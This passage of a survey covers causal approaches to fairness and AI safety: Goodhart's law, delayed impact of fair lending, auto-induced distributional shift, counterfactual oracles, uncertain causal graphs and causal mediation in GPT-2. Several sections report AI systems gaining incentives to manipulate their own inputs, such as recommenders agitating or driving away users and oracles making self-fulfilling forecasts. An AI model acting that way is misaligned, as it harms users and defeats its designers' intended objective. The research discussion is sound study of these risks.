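Safety researchers discuss failures like the card rule under the name Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen to a "regulator" who uses a metric to pursue a goal. The lending examples here are invented.

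| Variant | What breaks the link between metric and goal | In lending |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | selecting on an imperfect metric also selects for its errors | the top scorers are partly lucky and repay less often than their scores suggest |
| Extremal | selection reaches cases where the old relationship doesn't hold | the rule fits people with one to three cards, but somebody with twenty may be living on credit |
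| Causal | the regulator's own intervention changes the relationship | the lender sends every applicant two free cards |
| Adversarial | other people, with goals of their own, react | applicants open cards to raise their scores |

The paper divides the causal variant further, by whether a regulator sets the metric directly, as with the free cards, intervenes on a common cause of the metric and the goal, or intervenes on a variable that links the two. Applicants opening cards is an example of the "normal Cobra effect", which is a subtype of the adversarial variant and, according to the paper, also a form of causal Goodhart. The name comes from a story about colonial India, where the British supposedly paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

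The paper models a person under such an incentive by adding the regulator's metric to her existing goal: $G_A = G_{A_0} + M_R$. If her existing goal is to avoid effort, she makes the same choice as the applicant in Miller and colleagues' paper, who maximises her score minus her cost.

But they judge the result differently. Manheim and Garrabrant say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between metric and goal. Suppose the lender raises everyone's savings to $6,000. Repayment rises to 80% for everyone, which is an improvement by Miller and colleagues' definition. But everyone now holds three cards, so the number of cards no longer distinguishes one applicant from another, and a Goodhart effect has also occurred. Manheim and Garrabrant accept that such an effect doesn't have to make the outcome worse.

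The gaming in the original example has the opposite pattern. Everyone adds two cards, so cards still separate the two groups, and the lender can restore accuracy by deducting 20 points from every score. The next applicants still gain 10 points per card, so they also open two extra cards. The new rule is accurate, but everybody gains nothing from the effort, and somebody who can't get extra cards scores 40 although she has a 60% chance of repaying.

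Neither paper cites the other. Manheim and Garrabrant's seven references include nothing on strategic classification, and their last revision, in February 2019, came before Miller and colleagues' paper. Miller and colleagues do cite the 2019 paper on incentives by Everitt and colleagues, and distinguish their work from it. They study the incentives that a classifier gives to the people it classifies, while the safety paper studies the decision-maker's incentives. Carey and colleagues cited Miller and colleagues in turn in 2020, in a footnote crediting them with showing that incentives cannot be inferred without causal assumptions. The theorem is narrower, since it concerns designing incentives rather than inferring them.

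Later work on Goodhart's law has mostly tried to make it more exact. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adopts the four variants and calls the extremal one hard to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply as a system grows more powerful. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the damage depends on how often the gap between metric and goal is very large. If large gaps are common enough, pushing the metric further can harm the goal rather than just fail to help it. A 2025 workshop paper by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, *On the strength of Goodhart's law*, still describes causality as a central question in formalising the law.

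### When a fair lending rule lowers credit scores

A decision can also change people's circumstances without any strategy on their part. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it, so a lender's decisions affect who qualifies for later loans. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) ask whether common fairness criteria help a disadvantaged group once we count this effect.

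In their model, everyone with score $x$ repays with probability $\rho(x)$, whichever group they belong to. A loan changes the borrower's score by an average of

$$\Delta(x) = c_+\,\rho(x) + c_-\,(1 - \rho(x)),$$

where $c_+$ is the gain after repayment and $c_-$ the loss after default. The bank's profit has the same form with different constants. People who get no loan keep their scores. The delayed impact on a group is the average change in its members' scores.

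Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank $100 and raises the borrower's score by 50 points, while a default costs the bank $400 and lowers the borrower's score by 100 points. The disadvantaged group has 1,000 people and the other group has 9,000.

| Credit score | Chance of repaying | Bank's average profit per loan | Average change in score | Disadvantaged group | Other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
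| High | 90% | $50 | +35 | 100 | 5,400 |
| Middle | 70% | −$50 | +5 | 400 | 1,800 |
| Low | 20% | −$300 | −70 | 500 | 1,800 |

An unconstrained bank that maximises profit lends only to people with high scores. If it has to lend to the same share of each group, which is called demographic parity, its most profitable policy is to lend to 60% of each. The disadvantaged group is so much smaller than the other that making bad loans to it costs the bank less than giving up profitable loans to the larger group. If the bank instead has to lend to the same share of the people in each group who would repay, which is called equal opportunity, it does best by lending to 75% of them.

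| Policy | Loans to the disadvantaged group | Average change in that group's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 100 | +3.5 |
| Equal opportunity | 475 | +5.4 |
| Demographic parity | 600 | −1.5 |

Demographic parity does harm here because it makes the bank lend to 100 people with low scores, most of whom default. Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each lead to improvement, stagnation or decline, depending on the numbers, and that in some settings demographic parity causes a decline while equal opportunity doesn't. The unconstrained bank can't cause a decline in this example, because every loan that is profitable on average also raises scores on average.

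As the lending rate for a group rises, the average change in its scores climbs to a peak and then falls, eventually below zero. In the example, the peak is 5.5, when everyone with a high or middle score gets a loan. Liu and colleagues suggest that a lender with a good model of outcomes could aim for that peak, at some cost in profit. They also find that the fairness criteria do harm in fewer cases if the bank has been underestimating the disadvantaged group's ability to repay.

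The model needs much less causal knowledge than counterfactual fairness does, because it requires an account of how a loan changes a score but not of what race causes. But it treats refusal as harmless, although an applicant who is refused a loan she needs to repair her car may well end up worse off financially. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) later introduced a classification algorithm that keeps the probability of an unfair delayed impact below a limit the user sets.

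### Estimating what another policy would have done

Liu and colleagues assume that the bank knows all the probabilities in such a table. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2019) rewrites Liu and colleagues' model as a structural causal model in which a lending policy is the function that determines who gets a loan, so switching policies is an intervention on this function. This makes it obvious that the bank's records don't show whether the people it turned down would have repaid, because that outcome is a counterfactual.

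They tested two ways of filling the gap on simulated records from a profit-maximising bank. One fitted a regression to past loans and applied it to everybody the new policy would accept. The other also gave past decisions more weight the less likely they were under the old policy. The second method had smaller errors for both groups, and choosing thresholds with it led to better policies. The regression was worst for policies that lend to people with low scores, since the bank had rarely lent to them under the old policy. Neither method can work if the bank never lent to such people.

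A causal model also lets researchers change one actor at a time. Creager and colleagues imagined a credit bureau that, hoping to help, raises every score below 600 to 600. If the bank's cutoff for the minority group was under 600, the group's average outcome got worse, because the bank lent to people who looked creditworthy but weren't. The effect was stronger under demographic parity than under equal opportunity. In another simulation, they replaced each group's repayment rates with a pooled rate and followed the groups over several rounds of lending. Profits hardly changed, but the groups' score changes were much more sensitive to this error, so a bank that monitored only its profits could miss it.

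### Accuracy gained by losing people

One model that Creager and colleagues translate, from Hashimoto and others (2018), describes a service such as speech recognition. People whom the service misunderstands are more likely to stop using it. If users with an unusual accent are a minority, their number therefore shrinks, the next version trains on fewer of them, and more of them leave. Overall accuracy can rise as they leave, because it is measured only on the people who remain.

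Safety researchers worried about a system that learns to cause this. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. It cites neither Hashimoto's paper nor Liu and colleagues', although a recommender that drives away users it can't predict has the same effect as Hashimoto's speech recogniser. In Hashimoto's model the loss of users is a side effect of training, while Krueger and colleagues ask when training selects a system because it loses users.

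They separate three things that a causal influence diagram alone doesn't distinguish. An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* if the learning algorithm would find that behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and otherwise *hidden*. It is *pursued* if the trained system actually behaves that way. Ordinary training often hides an incentive because it evaluates only the current prediction, and a small change to the training procedure can reveal it.

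Krueger and colleagues built two simple tests for this. In one, a system predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best guess is zero for both. Guessing above 0.5 for one of them makes the other perfectly predictable in the next round. The guess adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes error later. The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

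| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round and loses a whole point in the next. The designers want an agent that considers only the current round, so it should defect.

Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed both tests. Agents often failed when the researchers added population-based training, which regularly replaces the worst of many learners with copies of the best. Large populations and frequent replacement made failure more likely. One reason is that selection over several rounds rewards learners whose earlier moves now benefit them. But agents also failed when selection was based on a single round. A learner that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, so it tends to be receiving the benefit of its earlier cooperation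 when the learners are compared. The same correlation caused Q-learning, which has no outer selection, to fail in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a starting point that the researchers had chosen to make failure possible.

Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner gets the benefit of its investment. This reduced failures to nearly the normal level in both tests, although small populations with very frequent replacement still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

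Swapping didn't work in the simulated news recommender that Farquhar and colleagues later borrowed for their path-specific objectives, because the copies of the environment drifted apart and what suited the users in one no longer suited those in another. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. At the same accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that a recommender has to be fairly good before it can exploit its influence. The simulation shows that two developers with the same data and the same measure of accuracy can end up with very different audiences, although, like Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, it isn't evidence about real users.

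### Predictions that bring about their own outcomes

A lender that expects an applicant to default may charge her more interest, which makes default more likely. This is an example of performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the distribution of the outcomes it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt set out the general framework in "Performative prediction" (2020), and Hardt had also worked on strategic classification and delayed impact. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that delayed impact can be seen as a case of performative prediction, even though Liu and colleagues don't use the framework. The card rule after the 20-point deduction is another case, since it is accurate only because applicants react to it.

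The safety version of the problem is older than the 2020 paper. In their first paper on incentives, Everitt and colleagues consider a system that only answers questions, which some researchers had proposed as a safer design than an agent that acts in the world. Suppose people ask it whether a company will go bankrupt within a week. If they trust the system, a prediction that the company will fail may frighten investors and cause the bankruptcy.

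A forecast can be accurate and still cause the failure it predicts. Suppose, for illustration, that the company has a 10% chance of failing if investors stay calm and a 95% chance if they panic, and that they panic at any forecast above 50%. Forecasts of 10% and 95% would each be correct if investors read them. The expected squared error is $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$ for the 10% forecast and $0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475$ for the 95% forecast. A system that minimises this error would therefore choose the 95% forecast, even though the resulting panic will probably ruin the company. The system would also pass a calibration test, because 95% of the companies it gives a 95% chance of failing do fail.

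In the causal influence diagram, a path runs from the answer through the state of the world to the reward, so the graph permits an incentive to control the world. Everitt and colleagues use the diagram to explain the *counterfactual oracle*, a remedy that Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2017. After each question, somebody tosses a biased coin.

- On heads, people read the answer and the system's reward is zero whatever happens.
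- On tails, nobody reads the answer. When the truth is known, a machine compares it with the answer and issues a reward of 1 or −1.

Heads removes the arrows into the reward, and tails removes the arrow from the answer to the world. The system can therefore influence the world only when its answer isn't rewarded. In the example, only forecasts that investors never see are rewarded, so the best forecast is 10%. The system has to answer without knowing how the coin landed, because otherwise it would have no reason to be accurate when people are reading.

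The oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, so the prediction may be wrong once somebody does. Sometimes people want this, as in Krueger and colleagues' example of a system that warns drivers of collisions so that the collisions don't happen. The design also requires some answers to go unread. This does little harm when the oracle predicts a share price, but a lender would have to decide some loans without consulting its own predictions. Creager and colleagues' estimator has a similar drawback, because it needs a bank that has sometimes lent to people it would normally refuse.

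When ignoring predictions at random is unacceptable, researchers can instead calculate the counterfactual from a causal model. Krueger and colleagues cite a medical data set in which pneumonia patients with asthma appeared to be at lower risk than others. These patients had done well because hospitals treated them more aggressively, so giving them less care on the basis of the prediction would have endangered them. Schulam and Saria proposed in 2017 that such models should predict how a patient would do under a specified treatment. Armstrong's oracle gets this kind of answer by experiment, while the hospital has to rely on assumptions about why doctors treated some patients differently from others.

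## What follows if the causal graph is wrong or unknown?

Suppose that 30% of a lender's applicants who work in warehouses have a disability, compared with 5% of those who work in offices, and that the lender gives warehouse workers lower scores. If the disability rates differ because warehouse work injures people, the causal arrow runs from job to disability. Changing an applicant's disability would then leave her job and score unchanged, so the lender's rule is counterfactually fair. If the rates differ because office employers turn disabled people away, the arrow runs from disability to job. Some applicants would then have had better scores without their disability, so the rule is not counterfactually fair. Data on jobs and disabilities alone can't show which graph is right, because any table that fits one also fits the other.

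The same difficulty arises with incentives. Suppose a recommender's logs show that users who see inflammatory posts are agitated afterwards. If the posts agitate them, and agitated users click more, a path runs from posts through opinions to clicks, and the graph permits an instrumental control incentive on opinions. If instead the recommender, which observes a model of each user's opinions, sends inflammatory posts to people who are already agitated, no arrow runs from posts to opinions, and there is no such incentive.

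The company could settle the second case by sending calm posts to a random half of its users. Fairness researchers can't assign disabilities at random, so they have had to find ways to work without being sure of the causal graph.

### How much of the graph can data supply?

Observational data show which variables are independent of which others, given the rest. Several graphs can imply the same independences, so a program that searches for the graph usually returns one with some arrows and some plain lines. A plain line means the data allow either direction. The user can then use background knowledge to add arrowheads.

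Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, work out what such an incomplete graph implies about fairness. A variable $T$ is a definite descendant of the sensitive attribute $A$ if it descends from $A in every graph that remains possible, a definite non-descendant if it does so in none of them, and a possible descendant otherwise. To classify $T$, they find the paths from $A$ to $T$ on which every edge could point away from $A$ and no edge joins two non-consecutive nodes, then collect the neighbours of $A$ on those paths.

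- If there are no such neighbours, $T$ is a definite non-descendant.
- If an arrow is known to run from $A$ to one of them, $T$ is a definite descendant.
- If two of them are not joined to each other, $T$ is also a definite descendant. If both arrows pointed into $A$, then $A$ would be a collider between unconnected variables. A collider of that kind leaves a trace in the data, and the program would have drawn the arrowheads. At least one arrow must therefore point away from $A$.
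- In all other cases, $T$ is a possible descendant.

In the lending example, disability has only one neighbour and no known arrow, so job is a possible descendant.

Developers can cautiously use only definite non-descendants or more boldly add possible descendants. Zuo and colleagues compared these approaches on random linear models, 100 for each graph size. They measured unfairness as the average difference between the actual and counterfactual predictions for a person.

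| Inputs to the predictor | Unfairness, 10 variables | Error, 10 variables | Unfairness, 30 variables | Error, 30 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.288 | 0.621 | 0.155 | 0.597 |
| Everything except $A$ | 0.200 | 0.637 | 0.143 | 0.601 |
| Definite non-descendants and possible descendants | 0.023 | 1.031 | 0.020 | 0.797 |
| Non-descendants in the true graph | 0 | 1.065 | 0 | 0.849 |
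| Definite non-descendants only | 0 | 1.137 | 0 | 1.024 |

With 10 variables, most of the lost accuracy comes from the fairness requirement itself. Enforcing fairness raises the error from 0.621 to 1.065 even when the developer knows the true graph, and not knowing the graph adds only 0.072 more. With 30 variables, not knowing the graph accounts for about two fifths of the loss. These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance, because the researchers derived the incomplete graphs from the true ones instead of learning them from data.

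Zuo and colleagues prove that the doubt disappears if nothing else in the graph causes the sensitive attribute, because every other variable is then either definitely a descendant of it or definitely not. That assumption is plausible for sex, which education and salary can't change. Kusner and colleagues in effect require it for all sensitive attributes, because they say that any cause of a sensitive attribute should count as sensitive too. Under that rule, the lender may not use an applicant's job, whichever graph is right.

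Zuo and colleagues applied this result to the mathematics grades of 395 school students. In the graph produced by the search program, sex influenced study time, going out, and drinking on weekdays and at weekends, but none of the other recorded attributes. Dropping those four, along with sex, raised the error only from 3.49 to 3.51, and the measured unfairness fell from 0.76 to zero. But the researchers measured unfairness with the same graph they had used to choose what to drop. With only 395 students, a search can easily miss a weak influence of sex on some other attribute, and that attribute would then be counted as fair. The method also assumes no hidden common causes.

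### Holding several models at once

Besides the direction of an arrow, experts can disagree about whether the arrow exists and which variables should keep their actual values in a counterfactual. *When Worlds Collide*, a 2017 paper by Russell, Kusner and the two other inventors of counterfactual fairness, considers a university that predicts which students will graduate on time. In one graph, race influences whether a student needs a job, which reduces study time. Another graph adds a direct influence of race on study time and of the job on graduation. Someone else might accept one of these graphs but say that hours of study are the student's own doing and should keep their actual value in the counterfactual.

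Requiring a predictor to be fair under every candidate model usually leaves nothing to predict with. In the invented hiring example, membership of group $A = 1$ adds two years of training. Suppose a second expert thinks it adds only one, and that the other year of the gap comes from where families live. An applicant with $A = 0$ and five years of training would have had seven years in group $A = 1$ according to the first model and six according to the second. A predictor that is fair under both must therefore treat six and seven years alike in group $A = 1$. The same argument applies to seven and eight years, and so on, until everybody gets the same prediction.

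Russell and colleagues therefore let a prediction differ from its counterfactual by up to a tolerance $\varepsilon$. If the employer gives 5 points for each year of training and subtracts 7.5 points from members of group $A = 1$, switching an applicant's group from 0 to 1 raises her prediction by 2.5 points under one model and lowers it by 2.5 under the other. Both changes are within a tolerance of 2.5 points. With a tolerance of 1 point, the employer could give only 2 points per year.

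To find such predictors automatically, they fit each candidate model, calculate each person's counterfactual features $x_i^{(j)}$ under model $j$, and minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \text{loss}_i + \lambda \sum_j \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max\big\{0,\ |f(x_i, a_i) - f(x_i^{(j)}, a')| - \varepsilon\big\}.$$

The second term penalizes every difference above the tolerance, and Russell and colleagues choose the smallest weight $\lambda$ that meets the requirement. If a model gives only a probability for the counterfactual, the difference must stay within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$. They reject the simpler method of averaging predictors that are each fair under one model, because the average may be unfair under every model.

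They tested the method on the law school data, using the two models from the original paper, and on the COMPAS data, using two graphs that differ in which variables influence the COMPAS score. As the tolerance shrank, accuracy fell from the level of an unconstrained predictor towards that of a constant one. In both tests they required the limit to hold for only 95% of people, which weakens a definition meant to protect individuals. A NIPS referee raised a more basic objection, that the method needs a list of fully specified models, with no explanation of where to get one.

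One answer is to ask experts, but combining their graphs can produce a loop. Suppose one expert draws $X \to Y \to Z$, another $Y \to Z \to X$ and another $Z \to X \to Y$. Each of the arrows $X \to Y$, $Y \to Z$ and $Z \to X$ appears in two of the three graphs, so a majority vote keeps all three arrows, which form a loop. Bradley and colleagues proved in 2014 that with three or more variables, no voting rule can simultaneously accept every set of loop-free graphs, always return a loop-free graph, decide each arrow impartially on the votes for that arrow alone, and avoid making one expert a dictator.

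In *Pooling of Causal Models under Counterfactual Fairness via Causal Judgement Aggregation*, Zennaro and Ivanovska (2018) drop the condition that each arrow be decided on its own votes. They take the arrows in order of their distance from the prediction and skip any that would close a loop. They also delete the sensitive attribute and its descendants, either before or after the vote. Suppose two of the lender's three experts think that warehouse work causes disabilities and one thinks that disability determines the job. Deleting before the vote removes job from the model on the one expert's opinion, while deleting after the vote keeps it. Deleting first is more cautious, but Zennaro and Ivanovska warn that it may leave no arrows. Their follow-up, *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* (2018), adds simulations that turn the pooled graph into predictions. Both papers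 illustrate their methods only on a toy case. Pooling also guarantees fairness only under the pooled graph, which will be wrong if an outvoted expert is right.

### Hidden common causes

A list of models can't cover every hidden variable that might influence two measured ones. In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) instead ask how much a hidden variable of a given strength could undermine counterfactual fairness. In their law school example, race influences college grades $G$ and the entrance exam score $L$, and grades influence the score. The usual model assumes that the background terms of $G$ and $L$ are independent. A hidden common cause, such as a quiet place to study, would make them correlated. The researchers can't estimate the correlation $p$ from the data, so they vary it.

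1. They fit the usual model and train a predictor on its background terms, which makes the predictor fair if that model is true.
2. They fit a second model in which the background terms have correlation $p$, and use it to work out what each student's grades and score would have been with a different race.
3. They give these counterfactual students to the original predictor. The average squared change in its predictions is the counterfactual unfairness at that $p$.

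An analyst can also work backwards by choosing an unacceptable level of unfairness, finding the smallest correlation that produces it, and asking an expert whether a hidden cause could plausibly be that strong. With more than two features, the worst case may not occur when every correlation is at its limit, so Kilbertus and colleagues search for it by gradient ascent. They applied this method to the 2014 staff survey of Britain's National Health Service, predicting employees' health from their satisfaction with their job, their manager and the organisation.

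In both data sets, the fair predictor's unfairness stayed below that of ordinary predictors at every correlation the researchers tried. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the two figures measure different things. For the ordinary predictors, the researchers measured the distance from the fair predictor's output, not the change when a person's race changes. The hidden causes they tried also linked the features only to each other, never to race. If all the equations were linear and there were two groups, this kind of correlation would cause no unfairness, because each group's averages would determine how far a change of race shifts the grades and scores. So the unfairness they found must come mainly from curves and interactions in the fitted equations.

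Analysts who don't want to guess a correlation can calculate the range that the data allow. *PC-Fairness* does this by sorting people into types. Suppose a college admits 60% of applicants with $A = 0$ and 80% of those with $A = 1$, and nothing influences both group and admission. However complicated the college's procedure is, each applicant belongs to one of four types: admitted in either group, rejected in either group, admitted only if $A = 1$ (a share $h$ of applicants), or admitted only if $A = 0$ (a share $u$). The admission rates imply that $h - u = 0.2$, and $h$ can't exceed 0.4, the share rejected when $A = 0$. So $h$ lies between 0.2 and 0.4, which means that between half and all of the rejected applicants with $A = 0$ would have been admitted with $A = 1$.

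In a larger graph, every variable has its own set of types, and each observed frequency is a sum of the probabilities of combinations of types. The method searches for the largest and smallest effects compatible with those sums. The bounds are as tight as possible because the search covers every model that fits the graph and the data. They remain valid with recanting witnesses or hidden common causes, and for functions of any shape. But the method can require a lot of computation, since a yes-or-no decision with ten yes-or-no causes already has $2^{1024}$ types. It also needs the graph as an input, so it can't help the lender who doesn't know which way the arrow points.

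### People who never reached the data

Most of these methods also assume that the people in the data are there for reasons unconnected with the problem. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) argues that this assumption usually fails. If nothing in the model causes sex, and all background terms are independent, then the men in a data set would on average have looked just like its women had they been born female. Researchers expect this in a randomised trial, where treatment is assigned at random, but it is hard to believe of law school applicants, because some of the men who applied might never have taken the entrance exam had they been born female.

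The cause is a collider, the decision to apply. Sex and grades both influence who applies, so among applicants, sex becomes correlated with the background variables that affect grades.

Fawkes and colleagues show that the assumption must be false for some data sets. Women were about 0.48 times as likely as men to appear in the Adult data. If a model with independent background terms had the right counterfactuals, every woman's chance of selection would be 0.48 times the chance she would have had as a man, whatever her characteristics, and so could not exceed 0.48. But the data include everyone in the census extract who worked a positive number of hours and earned more than $100, so women who met these conditions were certain to appear.

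The corresponding limit is 0.753 for the law school data and 0.421 for the German Credit data. Neither dataset has such a simple rule for who is included, so this test doesn't settle those cases, but passing it would not be evidence that the assumption holds. Fawkes and colleagues leave race out of the calculation because they consider the assumption implausible for race even in a whole population.

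Fawkes and colleagues conclude that a predictor that is fair under a model of this kind often achieves only demographic parity. The result also affects the experiments on the Adult data by Nabi and Shpitser and by Chiappa and Gillam, which need independent background terms to calculate path-specific effects.

### What designers know about their own systems

Researchers who study incentives have worked much less on uncertain graphs. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in *Agent Incentives* that the causal relationships must be known, but say the problem is "partially alleviated" because many of them follow from design choices. This is true of the arrows that engineers build. The company knows what its recommender observes and which program calculates the reward. When it rewards the recommender for predicted clicks, it can check that the prediction uses no data collected after the posts appeared.

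The company can't learn from its system's design whether posts change opinions. It can run an experiment, but opinions may take months to shift, clicks measure them poorly, and some users would have to see posts that the company suspects of harming them. Design helps even less with a system that predicts students' grades, because most of that system's graph describes society. Everitt and colleagues concluded that training gives such a system no incentive to be unfair by gender, but their graph had no arrow from gender to grades. If some teachers mark women down, the arrow exists, gender becomes a requisite observation, and the conclusion reverses.

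Adding an arrow to a diagram can create a path but can't close an open one, so a designer who is unsure about some arrows can draw all of them, provided they form no loop. Any incentive that the tests rule out in the larger diagram is also absent from the smaller ones. Zennaro and Ivanovska's prudent option works in the same way. Both approaches have the drawback that a diagram with every conceivable arrow rules out very little.

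### Finding the agent by experiment

A designer may also be wrong about which parts of a system are agents and what they pursue. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose using interventions to find out. They treat an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different consequences. Their graphs pair each ordinary variable with a second variable for the mechanism that produces it, so an experimenter can test whether changing one mechanism changes another.

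For the recommender, the experimenter could change how users' clicks depend on the posts and retrain the system. If its policy changes, choosing posts is a decision. To test whether clicks are a goal or only a means, the experimenter removes everything that clicks influence and repeats the experiment. If the policy still changes, clicks are a goal. The policy might also respond to how easily posts change opinions, but it would stop responding once clicks no longer depended on opinions, so opinions are only a means.

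This replaces an assumption about the diagram with evidence, but the evidence is hard to get. A recommender with frozen weights does not adapt, so every experiment has to include retraining. The experimenter must also choose the variables in advance and be able to change how users react, which is easy in a simulation and mostly impossible with real people.

### What a capable agent must have learned

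The agent may not know the graph either. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent can't remain ignorant of it if it makes optimal decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment. The causal model of the variables that matter for the agent's utility can then be deduced from its decisions.

The proof finds the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a recommender chooses between sport and music for users whose tastes it can't observe, and gets 20 clicks per 100 posts when the topic is a user's favourite and 10 otherwise. An experimenter tells it that a fraction $q$ of the users will be replaced by sports fans. If a share $m$ of the original users prefer music, the best choice switches from music to sport when $(1 - q)m = \tfrac{1}{2}$. An agent that switches at $q = 0.2$ therefore acts as if $m$ were 62.5%. By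 holding some variables fixed and changing others, the experimenter can recover how each variable depends on its causes. If the agent falls slightly short of the optimum, the recovered model is slightly wrong.

The theorem holds only under strong conditions. The agent must learn of each change and cope with a very wide range of them, and its decision must not affect the other variables that its utility depends on. The last condition excludes the recommender that profits from changing opinions, which is the case safety researchers worry about most.

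A successor by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), *General Agents Need World Models*, covers agents whose actions do change their surroundings. It considers an agent that fully observes its environment and can reliably achieve many different goals, each requiring a sequence of steps. The agent's choices between such goals reveal how likely each action is to lead to each result. These estimates become more accurate as the goals require more steps and the agent fails less often. An agent that only has to achieve immediate results need not have learned these probabilities. Real recommenders observe very little of their users' minds, and most have only one goal, so neither theorem implies that a recommender on today's platforms has a model of how opinions form.

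### Whose ignorance matters?

In the fairness work, only the analyst's ignorance of the graph matters. The lender's scoring rule doesn't need to contain the true graph, and it treats disabled applicants the same way whichever graph is correct. But whether that treatment is unfair depends on the graph, so an analyst who draws the arrow the wrong way may approve a harmful rule.

With incentives, the system's behaviour also depends on what it has learned. Designers who draw an arrow that the agent hasn't discovered worry about something that won't happen yet, but the dangerous error is to leave out an arrow that the agent has discovered. Theorems by Richens and his co-authors suggest that this error becomes more likely as agents become more general, because an agent that copes with many environments has to learn the influences that matter to its goals, including those its designers missed.

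In principle, an analyst could use a capable agent's decisions to recover the arrows missing from the causal graph. This would not be enough for counterfactual fairness, because the 2024 theorem covers what would happen under interventions. An agent can be optimal in every environment without learning what a particular rejected applicant would have achieved as a member of another group.

The two fields have hardly used each other's methods on this problem. Everitt and colleagues took their definition of counterfactual fairness from Kusner and colleagues but didn't discuss the techniques for uncertain graphs, even though Kusner and colleagues had helped develop two of them by 2019. Zuo and colleagues and Fawkes and colleagues both published after *Agent Incentives* but didn't use incentive diagrams.

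Some of the fairness methods would transfer with little change. An instrumental control incentive is a natural indirect effect, so the bounds in *PC-Fairness* apply to it once the agent's decision replaces the sensitive attribute. A company with only ordinary logs could calculate the smallest and largest number of clicks its recommender might gain by agitating users, even if hidden moods influenced both the posts and the clicks. The range would also roughly measure the incentive's strength, which the graphical tests can't do.

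## Do causal studies of language models serve both fairness and safety?

Path-specific effects are hard to measure in people because the same person cannot grow up in two different groups. They are much easier to measure in a language model, a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word. A researcher can run the model on a sentence, change one internal value, and run it on the same sentence again. Researchers used such experiments to find where gender bias is located in a model, then where facts are stored, and later to study how a model handles harmful requests.

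### One sentence in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, studied GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. After the prompt "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. If "man" replaces "nurse", the probabilities become 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change:

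$$\frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6.$$

At each layer, the model represents each word as a list of numbers, called activations. The prompt influences the activations, which influence the prediction, so the activations are mediators, like department choice at Berkeley. To find the direct effect, the researchers enter "man" but hold a chosen activation at its value for "nurse". To find the indirect effect, they enter "nurse" but give that activation its value for "man". The ratios in the last two rows of this table are invented.

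| Word in the prompt | Chosen activation comes from | Ratio of "he" to "she" | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | nurse | 0.14 | – |
| man | man | 13.1 | total, 92.6 |
| man | nurse | 11.2 | direct, 79 |
| nurse | man | 0.70 | indirect, 4 |

These are Pearl's natural effects on a proportional scale. Vig and colleagues point out that they avoid the usual obstacle to causal inference because they can observe the same sentence under any intervention. Even a recanting witness is not a problem, since a program can send one value of an activation along one path and a different value along the others.

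To study attention heads, the components that move information between words, the researchers used prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", where the stereotypical continuation is "was caring" and the alternative is "was screaming". They then changed "she" to "he". Intervening on 10 of the 144 heads in the 12-layer version of GPT-2 had as much effect as intervening on all of them. In the neuron experiments, which used prompts like the first one, changing about 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of changing them all. The neurons' separate effects added up to only 4.0, compared with 112.3 when the researchers changed all of them together, so testing neurons one at a time would miss most of the effect.

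The attention experiment is the better test of bias. If GPT-2 had no stereotype about nurses, "he" and "she" would be equally likely after "The nurse said that", but the total effect would still be 12.1, because replacing "nurse" with "man" would make "he" more likely. Some of the neurons with large effects may therefore represent ordinary grammatical gender, which a language model needs. In the sentence about the farmer, the total effect would be about zero for a model without the stereotype.

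### From gender to facts

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used the same analysis to find where a model stores facts. Its method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the first run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record every activation.
2. In the second, they add random noise to the words "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer.
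3. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one activation to its recorded value.

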